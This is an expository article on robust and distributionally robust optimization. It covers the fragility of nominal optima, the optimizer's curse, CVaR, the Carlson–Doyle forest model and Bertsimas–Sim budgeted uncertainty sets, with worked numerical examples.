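# Robust control and distributionally robust optimization as remedies for nominal optimization

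## Nominal optimization and the ways to protect against its errors

Nominal optimization means choosing the best decision for a single model, forecast or probability distribution that is treated as correct. A grid operator does this when scheduling power plants for tomorrow's forecast demand, and so does an engineer who tunes an autopilot on one set of equations for the aircraft. The resulting decision, called the nominal optimum, is the best available if the assumption holds, but it can do far worse than a decision that seemed inferior under that assumption if the assumption is slightly wrong.

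Robust optimization, distributionally robust optimization and robust control guard against the errors of nominal optimization. They replace its single assumption with a stated set of possibilities and look for the decision whose worst result within that set is least bad. In robust optimization, the possibilities are parameter values or disturbances (outside influences that the designer does not control, such as a gust or a demand surge), and they form an *uncertainty set*. In distributionally robust optimization, they are probability distributions, and they form an *ambiguity set*. Robust control applies the idea to feedback controllers, which measure a system and correct it as it runs. The protection usually worsens performance in normal conditions, a loss called the *price of robustness*, and does not cover possibilities outside the set.

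### Why small errors break a nominal optimum

Linear programs show the problem most clearly. A linear program minimizes a cost c·x over quantities x, subject to limits Ax ≤ b, where each row of A and its entry in b set one limit, say on hours of labour or tonnes of fuel. The optimum lies on the boundary of what the limits allow, usually at a corner where several of them hold with equality, because any slack in a limit that affects the cost could be used to reduce the cost further. If a coefficient in one of these binding limits is wrong, and the error is equally likely to be positive or negative, the plan breaks that limit half the time. The size of the error affects how badly the plan breaks the limit, but not how often. With ten binding limits and an independent error in each, all ten hold about once in a thousand cases.

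Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Linear Optimization* gives a small example. A drug maker with a budget of 100,000 dollars can extract its active agent from either of two raw materials. One costs 10,000 dollars per gram of agent and the other 9,995, so the nominal plan buys only the cheaper one, saving 0.05%, for a projected profit of 8,820 dollars. But the agent content of the cheaper material varies by 2% either way, four times as much as the 0.5% for the more expensive one. In half of all cases the agent runs short and output falls by 2%. Because the profit margin is thin, this cuts profit by about a fifth, to roughly 6,900 dollars.

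Larger problems can be much more sensitive to data errors. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, in *Robust Optimization*, examine PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. In one of its constraints, positive and negative terms of about 105,000 cancel almost exactly and leave the required 23.4. Most of the coefficients are numbers like −8.598819, which look like measurements or forecasts and are probably accurate to three or four digits at most. Errors of 0.1% in them can move the total by 105, about 450% of the required value. Random errors of up to 0.1% broke the constraint in half of the samples, as the symmetry argument predicts, and broke it by more than 150% in 18% of them.

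Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how often small data errors make the nominal optimum violate constraints in 90 NETLIB problems. They randomly perturbed the coefficients by 0.01%, except those in equality constraints and those that can be written as a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, which they treated as exact. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal optimum then violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The violation exceeded 100% in six of those 13 and reached 210,000% in the worst case, PILOT4.

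These figures need care because the rule for picking out uncertain coefficients is a guess based on their appearance, and measuring a violation against the right-hand side makes it look large when that side is a small remainder of large terms, as in the PILOT4 constraint. Most of the collection, 77 problems, stayed under the 50% mark, but nobody could have identified the other 13 by looking at their nominal solutions. Robust solutions that withstand errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem.

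Robustness can sacrifice more nominal performance than that. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) describes an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, designed to produce a strong signal in one narrow range of directions and almost none elsewhere. In the nominal design, the stray signal is at most 0.018, compared with about 1 for the main beam. Errors of 0.1% in the ring settings raise the stray signal to between 97 and 536, which makes the antenna useless. A robust design keeps it near 0.065 with or without the errors, more than three times the nominal figure. The sacrifice is much smaller for a load-bearing truss in the same survey. The nominal truss deforms 17 times as much under a stray load of 1% of the main load as under the main load itself. The robust truss fixes this and is only about 0.2% less stiff under the main load.

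### The optimizer's curse

Errors also distort the estimate of how well the chosen plan will do. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate taken alone is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. But the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

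If ten options are all worth 0 and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, the option with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 1.54 on average. The median provides a rough check. All ten estimates fall below a value v with probability F(v)¹⁰, where F is the standard normal distribution function, and this probability is one half at v ≈ 1.50. The mean is slightly higher than the median because the distribution of the maximum is skewed to the right. With three options the mean is about 0.85, and with thirty it is about 2.

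*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the general proof in two steps. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option, while its true value is at most as high. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's overestimate, which averages zero.

The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, their article gave an expected disappointment of 0.22. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54 after fixing a simulation error. Positively correlated errors also weaken the bias, since an error common to all the options cannot favour any one of them.

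An inflated estimate does not necessarily mean a bad choice. Among ten equal options no choice is better than another, and in the three-option case the decision maker still finds the best one 73% of the time. Inflation does harm when someone relies on the estimate itself, for instance to decide whether a project is worth starting, or when some estimates are noisier than others, because picking the maximum then favours the noisy ones. An optimization program with continuous variables compares infinitely many options, so it has many opportunities to select one whose estimate has a favourable error. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call closely related effects optimization bias and overfitting.

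Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The decision maker starts with a prior belief about the values, pulls each estimate towards it in proportion to the estimate's noise, and chooses using the adjusted estimates. If the prior is right, the expected disappointment is zero. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities should come from, which seems the right question because the prior is another nominal assumption that could be wrong.

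### Three objectives

Suppose a town must decide whether to build a levee. The levee costs 10 a year, flood or no flood. Without it, the town loses nothing in a dry year and 100 in a flood year. A town that plans only for the most likely outcome, a dry year, builds nothing. In symbols, x is the decision, Z is the uncertain quantity (here, whether there is a flood), and ℓ(x, Z) is the loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), sets out the alternatives in this notation.

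The expected-value objective averages the loss over a probability distribution P:

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x, Z)]$$

If floods come in 5% of years, going without the levee costs 5 a year on average and building it costs 10, so the town does not build. George Dantzig and E. M. L. Beale independently introduced programs of this kind in 1955, and the programs are a real advance on planning for the mean or the most likely case. But P is an assumption, and a decision maker who takes it as correct is still doing nominal optimization, with an assumed distribution in place of an assumed value. Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that a distribution for the true coefficients of PILOT4 makes sense, because those coefficients are fixed numbers that nobody knows exactly. They also doubt that a probabilistic guarantee means much to a person who takes the gamble only once, as with a pension. They accept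 such guarantees for call centres and e-mail systems, where thousands of repetitions make the average meaningful.

Under the worst-case objective of robust optimization, the town needs no probabilities, only an uncertainty set U of outcomes to withstand:

$$\min_x \; \max_{z \in U} \; \ell(x, z)$$

With a flood in U, the comparison is 100 against 10 and the town builds. It would also build if floods came once in ten thousand years. The standard complaint about this objective is that it counts every outcome in the set fully, however improbable. Later work eased this problem with budget sets, which limit how many quantities can take their worst values at once. For the drug maker, the worst-case plan works well. The company switches to the steadier raw material and is guaranteed a profit of 8,295 dollars, which is less than the 8,820 predicted under the nominal plan but more than the average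 of about 7,850 that the nominal plan actually earns.

The distributionally robust objective applies the worst case to the probabilities instead of the outcomes. The decision must do well on average under the least favourable distribution in an ambiguity set 𝒫:

$$\min_x \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x, Z)]$$

If the town believes that the yearly flood probability lies between 2% and 8%, the worst average loss without a levee is 8, and the town does not build one. If the upper end is 12%, it builds. An ambiguity set with a single member reduces to the expected-value objective, and one with every distribution on U reduces to the worst case, so the size of the set determines where a decision falls between the two. Somebody has to choose that size, and in this example the choice changes whether the town builds.

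### Separate origins

Operations researchers and control engineers came to these ideas by different routes. Kuhn and colleagues trace the distributionally robust approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor, a seller who must order stock before knowing demand. Scarf's seller knows only the mean and variance of demand and prepares for the worst distribution that fits them. In 1973, A. L. Soyster proposed solving linear programs so that the solution stays feasible for all data in a given set. His solutions gave up a lot of nominal performance, and the field saw little activity until the late 1990s, when Ben-Tal, Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and others revived it with less conservative sets and much faster algorithms.

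The optimal control theory of the 1960s computes the best controller for one linear model with random noise of a known kind. During the 1970s engineers grew uneasy about its reliance on the model, and in 1978 John Doyle gave a counterexample in which an optimal controller tolerates almost no model error. Robust control grew out of these concerns. Its practitioners include the gap between model and system in the design problem, and they worry first about stability, since a feedback loop designed with the wrong model can amplify small errors until the system fails.

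### Known risks, unknown probabilities and the tail

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, as in a lottery, from situations where they are partly or wholly unknown, which are now usually called ambiguity. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that this difference affects people's choices. In his example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this, because avoiding that urn when betting on red suggests a belief that it holds fewer red balls than blue, while avoiding it when betting on blue suggests the opposite.

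Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized such preferences in 1989. Their decision maker holds a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set, which is the distributionally robust objective with gains in place of losses. Kuhn and colleagues also cite experiments in which people, and even rhesus macaques, avoid ambiguous bets. These experiments do not show that the criterion leads to good decisions. A case for using it has to rest on how the decisions turn out.

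Ambiguity is about not knowing the distribution. A decision maker who does know it may still care more about the rare, large losses at its far end, the tail, than about the average. The average can look fine while the tail is very long, as in a model of forests whose firebreaks maximize the expected yield. A common measure of the tail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst given percentage of cases. For a loss L and a worst fraction α,

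$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

If the town has no levee, the flood probability is 5% and α = 10%, half of the worst tenth of years are flood years, so the CVaR is 50, compared with 10 with the levee. Value at risk, an older measure, is the loss that the town has a 90% probability of not exceeding. Without the levee it is 0, so it doesn't reflect the possible flood loss. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) showed that CVaR handles uneven distributions like this one, and that linear programming can minimize it even in large problems.

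They also showed that CVaR is coherent, meaning it satisfies a short list of axioms, including that pooling two positions never raises the total risk. Under mild conditions, every coherent risk measure equals a worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. For CVaR at 10%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as the original does. In the levee example, this allows a flood probability of up to 50%, which gives an expected loss of 50, the same as before. Minimizing CVaR under a trusted distribution is therefore the same calculation as minimizing the worst-case expected loss when that distribution is distrusted, with α setting the degree of distrust.

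## How risk aversion shortens the tail in a model of optimized forests

In the late 1990s, physicist Jean Carlson and control engineer John Doyle, who published the 1978 counterexample, introduced the model forest with the good average and the long tail in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. A forester plants trees on a square grid and leaves some cells empty. One spark lands on a random cell. If it hits a tree, the fire burns the whole connected patch of trees and stops only at empty cells. The yield is the fraction of the grid that still has trees afterwards. The forester knows how likely the spark is to land on each cell, for instance from past fires, and arranges the empty cells to maximize the average yield.

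The best arrangements are compact patches of trees separated by thin firebreaks, with smaller patches where sparks are more common. On a 32 by 32 grid, Carlson and Doyle reached average yields above 0.9 by adding trees one at a time, each in the cell where it raised the expected yield most. Random planting does much worse, because a single connected patch spans a large grid once trees fill about 59% of it. *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) shows that similar patterns can also arise without a designer, in grids that evolve by mutation and selection.

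Carlson and Doyle named such states highly optimized tolerance. The forest withstands the sparks the forester planned for very well, but a gap in a firebreak or a change in where sparks fall can lead to great damage. Carlson and Doyle suggested that power grids, computer networks and living organisms share this pattern, though they called the model "at best remotely connected with forest management".

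### From patch sizes to fire sizes

In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved a continuous version of the model. The forest has area 1. The spark density p(r) is the probability per unit area that the spark lands at location r, and s(r) is the area of the patch around r, all of which burns if the spark lands there. Firebreaks take up an area a per unit of length. On a grid with L cells to a side, a is 1/L, the width of one line of empty cells.

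In two dimensions, a patch of area s has a boundary proportional to √s, so it needs an amount of firebreak proportional to 1/√s for each unit of its area. In d dimensions this becomes s^(−1/d), and the average yield is

$$Y = 1 - \int p(r)\,s(r)\,d^dr \;-\; a g d \int s(r)^{-1/d}\,d^dr$$

The first integral is the average area burned and the last term is the cost of the firebreaks. The factor g depends on the shape of the patches and equals 1 for squares. Enlarging a patch raises the first loss and lowers the second. At the best size the two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to s is zero at every location:

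$$p = a g\, s^{-(d+1)/d} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \left(\frac{ag}{p}\right)^{d/(d+1)}$$

In two dimensions the patch size is therefore proportional to p^(−2/3). Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the patches are 100 times as large. If sparks were equally likely everywhere on a 128 by 128 grid, the formula would give about 25 patches, each with 4% of the forest, and an average yield of 0.88.

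The distribution of fire sizes follows from how often the spark lands in a large patch. Suppose that the sparks follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, densest at one point and thinning out in all directions. For this distribution, the probability that the spark lands somewhere with a density below p is simply p divided by the peak density. Patches of size s or larger lie where the density is at most ag·s^(−3/2), so

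$$P(\text{fire} \ge s) \;\propto\; s^{-3/2}$$

Differentiating gives a probability density of fire sizes proportional to s^(−5/2). In d dimensions the exponent of the density is 2 + 1/d if the spark density falls off as the exponential of minus the d-th power of distance. Similar distributions with faster or slower exponential decay add only logarithmic corrections. If the spark density has a power-law tail, the exponent changes. Newman and colleagues checked the result in simulations on a line of 10,000 cells and a 128 by 128 grid, and the slopes agreed well with the formula.

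This relation is a power law. Each tenfold increase in size makes a fire about 32 times rarer, however large the fire already is, so enormous fires remain possible. The forester creates this tail by placing few firebreaks where sparks are rare. The sparks are not its source, since they follow a normal distribution, which thins out extremely fast. Placing few firebreaks in these areas is sensible for limiting the average loss, because an area with 1,000 times fewer sparks and patches 100 times as large still has an expected loss per unit of area that is ten times smaller.

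### A forester who dislikes large losses

An average counts one fire that burns half the forest the same as fifty fires that burn 1% each. Newman and colleagues compare this with a gambler who has a favourable bet. Staking everything in every round maximizes the expected winnings, but sooner or later it ruins the gambler. Their forester instead maximizes the average of a utility function:

$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

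With α = 1, this is the yield again. With α below 1, the forester is risk-averse, and an extra acre burned counts more when the fire is already large, with weight (1−s)^(α−1). At α = −3, an acre lost after half the forest has burned counts 16 times as much as the first acre. For any α below zero, losing the entire forest has a utility of minus infinity. Newman and colleagues call this variant *constrained optimization with limited deviations*, or COLD.

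The calculation goes as before, except that the total amount of firebreak is now fixed and the weight multiplies the spark density. The best patch sizes satisfy

$$p\, s^{(d+1)/d}\,(1-s)^{\alpha-1} = \lambda$$

where λ is a constant that depends on how much firebreak is available. For small patches the factor (1−s)^(α−1) is close to 1, and the yield maximizer's rule returns. As s approaches 1, the factor grows without limit, so only a place with almost no sparks can have a patch that covers nearly the whole forest. For the same normal distribution of sparks in two dimensions,

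$$P(\text{fire} \ge s) \;\propto\; s^{-3/2}\,(1-s)^{1-\alpha}$$

The new factor hardly affects small fires. For a fire that burns 1% of the forest, it is 0.96 when α = −3 and 0.94 when α = −5. For a fire that burns half the forest, it is 1/16 and 1/64, and for one that burns the whole forest, it is zero in both cases. At α = −5, the original power law holds for only about the first 20% of the range of fire sizes.

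These factors somewhat overstate the gain, because they compare designs with the same λ. If the amount of firebreak is held fixed instead, λ has to rise, because the forester splits the large patches with firebreaks taken from areas where sparks are common, and the patches there grow. Manning, Carlson and Doyle describe the same tradeoff in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, where a heavy penalty on large events leads to more small ones and a larger average loss. The utilities also still follow a power law. At α = −3, the density of very bad utilities falls with an exponent of 7/3, because the harm the forester attaches to a huge fire grows as the fire becomes rarer.

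### What the protection costs

On a 128 by 128 grid with normally distributed sparks, Newman and colleagues found an average yield of 0.904 for the yield-maximizing design (α = 1), 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. They describe the 1.8% drop at α = −5 as small next to the reduction in large losses. But the share of the forest lost to fires and firebreaks together rises by one sixth, from 0.096 to 0.112. The yields come from the grid and the formula for the shortened tail comes from the continuous model, so the drop in yield and the shortening of the tail were not measured on the same forest.

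The drop in yield from 0.904 to 0.888 is small partly because firebreaks in this model take up little space. A line of empty cells across the whole grid uses 1/128 of the area, or 0.8%, so the entire drop equals the area of two such lines. Manning and colleagues show that the yield approaches 1 for every distribution of sparks as the grid grows. A line across an N by N grid uses 1/N of the area, which shrinks towards zero, yet it still stops every fire. With lines spaced, say, √N cells apart, both the firebreaks and the largest possible fire take up a vanishing share of the forest. Manning and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the grid model, since real firebreaks are expensive to cut and maintain.

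Newman and colleagues say in a note that the loss from risk aversion could be larger if firebreaks were expensive, or in the models from Doyle and Carlson's *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (2000). Those models divide a limited stock of protective resources among categories of events. This qualification matters because the resource models fit real fires better. In data Newman and colleagues cite, the probability of a fire of at least size s falls roughly as s^(−1/2), so a tenfold larger fire is only about three times rarer, not 32 times. The resource models give this exponent in two dimensions. Manning and colleagues report that these models also match data on web files and power outages, and they know of no clear real case that matches the continuous forest model.

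They also find that the continuous model breaks down where firebreaks are far apart. In a one-dimensional model with separate, sharp firebreaks, the exponent for P(fire ≥ s) falls from 2 among small fires to 1 among large ones. The continuous formula is therefore least reliable for the largest patches, which are the patches risk aversion is supposed to shrink. The forest model is good evidence that giving up a little average yield can make the tail much shorter, but its 1.8% loss is little guide to the loss in other systems.

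### Sparks in the wrong places

Both foresters know the spark distribution. Risk aversion changes how much a large fire matters to them, but it does not account for errors in that distribution, which distributionally robust methods address directly. Carlson and Doyle considered a forest designed for normally distributed sparks that then receives uniformly distributed ones. Each patch now burns with a probability equal to its share of the area, so the largest patches are the most likely to burn. In the continuous model, a fire that burns between 1% and 10% of the forest is then as likely as one that burns between 0.1% and 1%, instead of 32 times rarer. A single tree growing in a firebreak does similar harm by letting fire pass from one patch into the next. Feedback controllers can be fragile in a comparable way. Carlson and Doyle mention the common engineering remedy of backing off from the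 peak yield, here by planting less densely.

Newman and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the risk-averse design would also be more robust to such errors. Its largest patches are smaller, so a fire burns less of the forest when a gap joins two patches or a spark lands in an unexpected place.

The formulas support the conjecture for uniform sparks. The risk-averse rule is the yield maximizer's rule with the spark density p replaced by p(1−s)^(α−1). The risk-averse forester therefore plants as a yield maximizer would if sparks were more common in the quiet areas, much as minimizing CVaR amounts to distrusting the given distribution. This makes the patches more equal in size, and for a fixed amount of firebreak, equal patches lose the least to uniform sparks. But if sparks turn out to be even more concentrated at the known danger spot than the forester believed, the risk-averse design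 loses more than the yield-maximizing one, because its patches there are larger.

No direct test of the conjecture seems to exist. The closest is an experiment in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011). The researchers divided a forest of 128 by 128 cells into equal square plots, from a single plot up to one per cell, each with its own owner. Each owner maximized the yield of their own plot, less any planting costs, with lightning most likely in one corner of the forest. The researchers then moved the centre of the lightning distribution to random places, 30 to 80 times for each case, and measured how the forests performed without replanting.

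Forests with 16 to 1,024 owners suffered much less from the move than the forest with one owner. With fewer than 256 owners, they also performed nearly as well as the single-owner forest under the original lightning. This was because owners far from the dangerous corner built firebreaks against fires from their neighbours' plots, so the firebreaks were spread almost evenly over the forest. But in every setting that Vorobeychik and colleagues tried, the tail grew heavier as the number of owners rose.

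These owners were not risk-averse, so the experiment does not settle the conjecture. It does show that a forest can become less sensitive to misplaced lightning while its tail gets longer. The divided forest and the risk-averse one both have firebreaks where fires seldom start, and these firebreaks probably explain the protection better than the length of the tail does.

Researchers who study the management of real forests have begun to plan for a range of fire outcomes. *Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization*, a 2026 paper, uses 30-year simulations under two climate scenarios to define outcomes from no fire to very severe fires. It then looks for a mix of management regimes that performs acceptably over the whole range. The range is an estimate. The simulated fires do not repeat within the 30 years, so the researchers had to infer the variance of fire losses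 from Taylor's law, an empirical rule that relates a quantity's variance to its mean.

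## Robust optimization and the price of robustness

How much a robust plan gives up depends largely on the shape of its uncertainty set, and one linear constraint is enough to show why. Suppose that a haulier loads a truck with x_j units of each of n goods. A unit of good j weighs a_j, and the total must not exceed the limit b:

$$\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$$

The haulier knows each weight a_j only to within d_j of a nominal value ā_j, so a_j = ā_j + d_j z_j, where the error z_j lies between −1 and 1. Good j can therefore exceed its nominal load by at most d_j x_j. A robust plan keeps a buffer between the nominal load and the limit, and the uncertainty set determines how large the buffer must be.

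### The box, the ellipsoid and the budget

Soyster's 1973 method uses a box, in which all the errors can take their worst values at once, so the buffer is the sum of all the terms d_j x_j. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's ellipsoid limits the sum of the squared errors to Ω², so the errors cannot all be extreme together, and the buffer becomes Ω√(Σ(d_j x_j)²). In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim instead let at most Γ errors take their worst values at once, so the buffer is the sum of the Γ largest terms. Γ, the *budget of uncertainty*, can be fractional. With Γ = 2.5, the buffer covers the two largest terms and half of the third largest. Γ = 0 gives the nominal plan and Γ = n gives the box.

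If 200 goods could each be 1 kg too heavy, the box requires a buffer of 200 kg. For independent errors that average zero, the ellipsoid keeps the probability of an overload below exp(−Ω²/2), so a 1% limit needs Ω ≈ 3.03 and a buffer of 43 kg. Bertsimas and Sim's budget meets the same limit with Γ = 33.9 and a buffer of 34 kg. The ellipsoid can require a smaller buffer than the budget when a few terms dominate. If 34 of the 200 goods could be 1 kg too heavy and the other weights were almost exact, the same budget would still require 34 kg, and the ellipsoid 18 kg.

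The budget's main advantage is computational. The square root in the ellipsoid's buffer turns a linear program into a second-order cone program. Solvers handle such programs well when the decisions are continuous, but *A Parametrized Complexity View on Robust Scheduling with Budgeted Uncertainty* (2026) notes that ellipsoids typically make problems with discrete choices intractable. The budget set avoids this difficulty when only the costs are uncertain. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) restates the central result that an efficient algorithm for the nominal discrete problem yields an efficient one for the robust problem. The budget is also easy to interpret. In *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026), it is the number of products whose demand can reach its worst case at the same time.

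### How duality produces a linear program

Writing out the budgeted constraint directly would require one inequality for every group of goods that could all be heavier than expected at the same time. With 200 goods and Γ = 34, there are more than 10³⁸ such groups. Linear programming duality replaces these inequalities with a short list.

For a fixed load x, the buffer is the optimal value of a small linear program that picks the most damaging errors:

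$$\max_z \sum_j d_j x_j z_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j z_j \le \Gamma, \;\; 0 \le z_j \le 1$$

Every linear program has a dual, and when the program has a finite optimum, the dual has the same optimal value. Here the dual is a minimization over a number p and a number q_j for each good:

$$\min_{p,q} \; \Gamma p + \sum_j q_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad p + q_j \ge d_j x_j, \;\; p, q_j \ge 0$$

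To illustrate the equality, suppose three goods have possible excesses of 5, 3 and 1 kg and the budget is 2. The worst case is 5 + 3 = 8. In the dual, p = 3 requires q = (2, 0, 0), which gives 2·3 + 2 = 8. Both p = 4 and p = 0 give 9, and no choice of p gives less than 8.

The last step puts the dual into the original constraint and drops the minimization:

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \Gamma p + \sum_j q_j \le b, \qquad p + q_j \ge d_j x_j, \qquad p, q_j \ge 0$$

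Dropping the minimization is safe because every permitted p and q gives a total at least as large as the true buffer. If the load fits with any of these totals, it fits with the true buffer. Dropping the original maximization would fail, since the solver would pick harmless errors. The problem is now linear in x, p and q, so an ordinary solver can choose all of them together. If some x_j can be negative, |x_j| replaces x_j, which adds a few linear inequalities.

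Each uncertain constraint needs its own copy of the extra variables, which can slow the solver. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021), in *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, compared the budget set with a similar set that lets constraints share most of these variables. On a problem with 10 possible facilities, 50 customers and demands that vary by 20%, the second set cut the median solution time from 4.8 seconds to 0.014 seconds, but its worst-case cost was nearly 10% higher for the same guaranteed protection.

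### How large the budget must be

When all the terms are equal, the load breaks the limit only if the errors z_j add up to more than Γ. For independent errors that average zero and lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this:

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right)$$

Bertsimas and Sim proved that the bound also holds for unequal terms when the errors have symmetric distributions, and Bertsimas and colleagues later proved it without assuming symmetry. A modest budget can be enough because independent errors partly cancel, so their sum typically grows with √n, while the box's buffer grows with n.

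With 200 terms, the formula needs Γ = 42.9 for a 1% limit. Bertsimas and Sim's tighter bound, which is close to 1 − Φ((Γ−1)/√n), with Φ the standard normal distribution function, brings this down to 33.9. The share of the terms that the budget must cover falls quickly as their number grows:

| Uncertain terms (n) | Γ for a 1% limit | Share of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 84% |
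| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

The uncertainty set can protect the plan without containing the actual errors. If every good is exactly 1 kg too heavy or 1 kg too light, all 200 errors are at an extreme, so they always lie outside a set with Γ = 33.9. The truck still stays within its limit 99% of the time because the light goods offset the heavy ones. A set that contained the actual errors 99% of the time would have to be much larger, which would make the plan much more conservative.

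The budget can be smaller still if the errors are known to have symmetric distributions with a single peak at zero. Bertsimas and colleagues show that the exponent then triples, so even the simple formula needs only Γ ≈ 25 for 200 terms. They also give bounds that a planner can calculate after solving the problem, when the actual slack in each constraint is known. In the facility problem these were much tighter, partly because many facilities stayed closed and so could not run out of capacity. All these bounds apply to one constraint at a time. If each of ten constraints has at most a 1% chance of failing, the general guarantee is only that there is at least a 90% chance that none fails.

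### Two tests with different prices

Bertsimas and Sim measured the price of robustness on a knapsack problem, in which a planner chooses from 200 items to maximize total value while keeping total weight under a limit. With the nominal weights, the best selection is worth 5,592. Full protection against the uncertain weights lowers that value by 5.5%, while a budget that keeps the probability of exceeding the limit below 0.57% lowers it by only 1.54%.

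The budget reduces the loss in the objective much less on PILOT4, the test problem with the nearly cancelling terms. Bertsimas and Sim let its uncertain coefficients vary by up to 2%. The robust solutions in the NETLIB study gave up less than 1% of the objective, but they withstood errors only one-twentieth as large. On PILOT4, full protection worsens the objective by 7.11%, and even weak protection worsens it by 3.68%. Bertsimas and Sim suggest that this is because each constraint has few uncertain coefficients. The table supports this explanation: with five terms, a 1% limit requires full protection, and with one term, a budget of 1 is full protection. A few errors are less likely to cancel than many, so counting the uncertain terms in each constraint helps a planner judge how much a budget will reduce the loss.

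The knapsack percentages are easy to interpret because only the items' weights are uncertain, so the value of any selection is known. When prices are uncertain, the robust objective includes price rises that may never happen. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026), a study of local bodies that buy electricity for residents, defines the price of robustness as the relative increase in optimal cost over the plan with Γ = 0. The worst-case price adjustment in its objective rises with Γ at first, then falls because more cautious plans buy less on the market. A planner should therefore also calculate what the robust plan costs at ordinary prices.

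### Errors that move together

The low price of robustness in the knapsack test depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that one faulty scale weighed all 200 goods, and that it was equally likely to have read 1 kg too low on every item or 1 kg too high on every item. If it read too low, the load exceeds its nominal weight by 200 kg, far more than the 34 kg buffer. The probability of an overload therefore rises from 1% to 50%, and no budget below 200 reduces it.

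Much weaker dependence also raises the risk of an overload. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the total rises from 14 to 47 kg. The probability of an overload is then about 23%, assuming the total is roughly normally distributed.

Bertsimas and Sim's reply is to model the common causes. In their factor model, independent sources η_k drive the weights:

$$a_j = \bar a_j + \sum_k g_{kj}\,\eta_k$$

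The number g_kj gives the effect of source k on good j. The budget now limits how many sources take their worst values at once, and the same duality argument applies. The faulty scale is a single source, so any useful budget covers it fully and the buffer is 200 kg. If ten independent scales each weighed 20 of the goods, the table would give Γ = 8.4 and a buffer of 168 kg. The factor model restores the guarantee, but someone must identify the sources, and most of the savings are lost when there are few of them.

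A planner who cannot identify the sources has only weak bounds. Without assuming independence, Bertsimas and colleagues bound the probability of an overload by exp(−Γ²/2n²) for the budget set. For 200 terms and Γ = 33.9, this guarantees only that the probability is at most about 99%. They also give a bound for errors whose variances and correlations are known. Limiting the probability to 1% then requires a buffer of nearly ten standard deviations, or 141 kg for the truck even if the errors are uncorrelated.

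### Decisions that can wait

The haulier fixes the whole load before learning any of the weights. Many planners can postpone some decisions. A grid operator, for example, chooses a day ahead which power plants to start, then sets their output on the day. In *adjustable robust optimization*, also known as adaptive robust optimization, the planner fixes some quantities at the start and chooses a rule for setting the others based on the observed errors.

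*Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a small example in which a producer expects two units of renewable power in each of two periods and covers any shortfall with very expensive imports. The supply errors u₁ and u₂ satisfy |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1, so the two periods cannot both lose a full unit. This limit does not help a fixed plan, because each period's constraint must hold in that period's worst case. The producer can therefore plan to use only one unit per period, or two in total. A producer who instead uses 2 + u_i in each period i uses 4 + u₁ + u₂ in total, which is never less than three.

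Finding the best possible rule is usually intractable. The common compromise, which goes back to work by Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2004, is an affine decision rule:

$$y(u) = y_0 + V u$$

The planner optimizes the base plan y₀ and the response coefficients V in advance. Under this rule, each constraint is still linear in the errors, provided the errors do not also multiply the adjustable decisions. The duality steps then work as they did for the truck.

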